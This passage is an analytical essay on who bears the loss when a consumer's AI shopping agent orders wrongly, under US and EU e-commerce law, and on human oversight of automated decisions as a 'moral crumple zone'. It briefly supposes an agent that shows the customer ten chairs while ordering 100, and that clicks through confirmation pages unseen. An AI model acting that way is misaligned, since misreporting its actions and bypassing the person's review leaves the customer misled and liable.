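Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's software, which the act calls an "electronic agent". Suppose a customer wants ten chairs from an online shop but types 100. The customer can avoid the effect of the mistake if the shop's ordering software gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The customer must also tell the shop promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the chairs, and not have used or benefited from them.

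If the shop adds a page that shows "100 chairs" and asks the customer to confirm, the customer can no longer get out of the order this way. The act's official comment gives a confirmation screen as an example of an opportunity to prevent the error, and under the act that opportunity counts even if the customer doesn't use it. A customer who clicks through without reading has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake or the shop's returns policy, which may be less generous.

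If 100 customers made this kind of mistake without a confirmation page, all of them could use section 10. With the page, perhaps 60 would notice and correct the number, but the other 40 would lose their protection under the section. The page would reduce the number of wrong orders and move the risk of the rest from the shop to the customers.

The law is less clear when the customer typed "10" and their own AI agent entered 100. Section 10 covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with the other side's software. A court might treat the agent as the customer's tool and its error as the customer's own, or it might decide that the section doesn't cover the agent's error at all. Either way, the shop would have a good argument that it offered a chance to correct the order, even if the agent clicked through the confirmation page without showing it to anyone.

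If the agent showed the customer the 100 chairs before the final click, the customer's position would be even worse, because the shop could point to their approval. But if the agent showed ten and ordered 100, the click would be poor evidence that the customer agreed to 100. Binding the approval to what the customer saw would therefore help in a dispute as well as against tampering. Payment authentication rules already do something similar for the payee and the amount. Another section of the act allows software agents to form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did, so the customer might still be held to the order without a click.

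Article 11 of the EU's E-Commerce Directive requires online sellers to give buyers effective ways to find and correct input errors before they place an order. Businesses can agree to drop this requirement between themselves, but not for consumers. The directive doesn't cancel a mistaken order, so national law decides whether the order stands. A separate EU rule requires the button for a paid order to carry a label such as "order with obligation to pay", and a consumer isn't bound by the order if the seller leaves the label out. Consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, but not from a hotel booking for fixed dates.

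These rules assume that a person is using the seller's website. A shopping agent could fill in the order, pass the correction page and press the labelled button while the buyer sees only the agent's own approval card. The seller would have met its duties, but the buyer might never have seen the warning that the order costs money.

No court appears to have decided in 2025 or 2026 who pays when a consumer's AI agent buys the wrong thing. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, filed in November 2025, involves a shopping agent, but the dispute is over whether the agent may enter customers' Amazon accounts without Amazon's permission. Regulators have said more about companies than about their customers. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports the ICO's warning that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when their AI acts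 autonomously. That warning is about data protection, so it doesn't settle who pays for a mistaken purchase.

### Blame without control

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that they expect people to do tasks, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes, that the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. Green argues that these rules can make matters worse by giving governments a reason to adopt flawed systems, because a person appears to be in control.

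Under British rules, if the benefits office convinces the regulator that the caseworker is meaningfully involved, the refusals no longer count as solely automated, and claimants lose the safeguards attached to automated decisions. If the caseworker was in fact clicking "approve" without reading the cases, claimants would be worse off than if the refusals had been openly automated. They would still have some protection. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on public bodies in the UK, notes that other review and transparency duties often apply outside Article 22.

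Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it. Before introducing the agent, the benefits office would have to test whether caseworkers catch wrong refusals. This is a much stronger requirement than giving the caseworker a button to approve decisions, but it would cost more and delay systems that might be better than the people they replace.

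In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator can take the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology and its makers, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators received much of the early blame. They thought a valve was closed because of a light in the control room, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the valve was stuck open.

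An approval card can put a person in much the same position, as with the firm's owner, whose name is logged beside the forged invoice. The caseworker didn't choose the agent, write the refusals or set the quota of 200, but their name is on each decision.

There is still a good case for making a named person responsible. A wrongly refused claimant needs someone who can reverse the decision, and an office where nobody is responsible can keep blaming the software. Uber's drivers lost their income after a notice, apparently without personal contact. A named person may also refuse to approve something they would have to defend, though sanctions haven't stopped lawyers from citing invented cases in court filings.

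These arguments don't require the named person to be the one who clicks. The caseworker can fairly be held responsible for ignoring evidence on the screen if they had time to read it. The manager who set the quota should answer for how much time the caseworker had, and whoever chose the agent should answer for how often it drafts wrong refusals. If the office names only the caseworker, the people who could reduce the quota or switch off the agent have less reason to do so.
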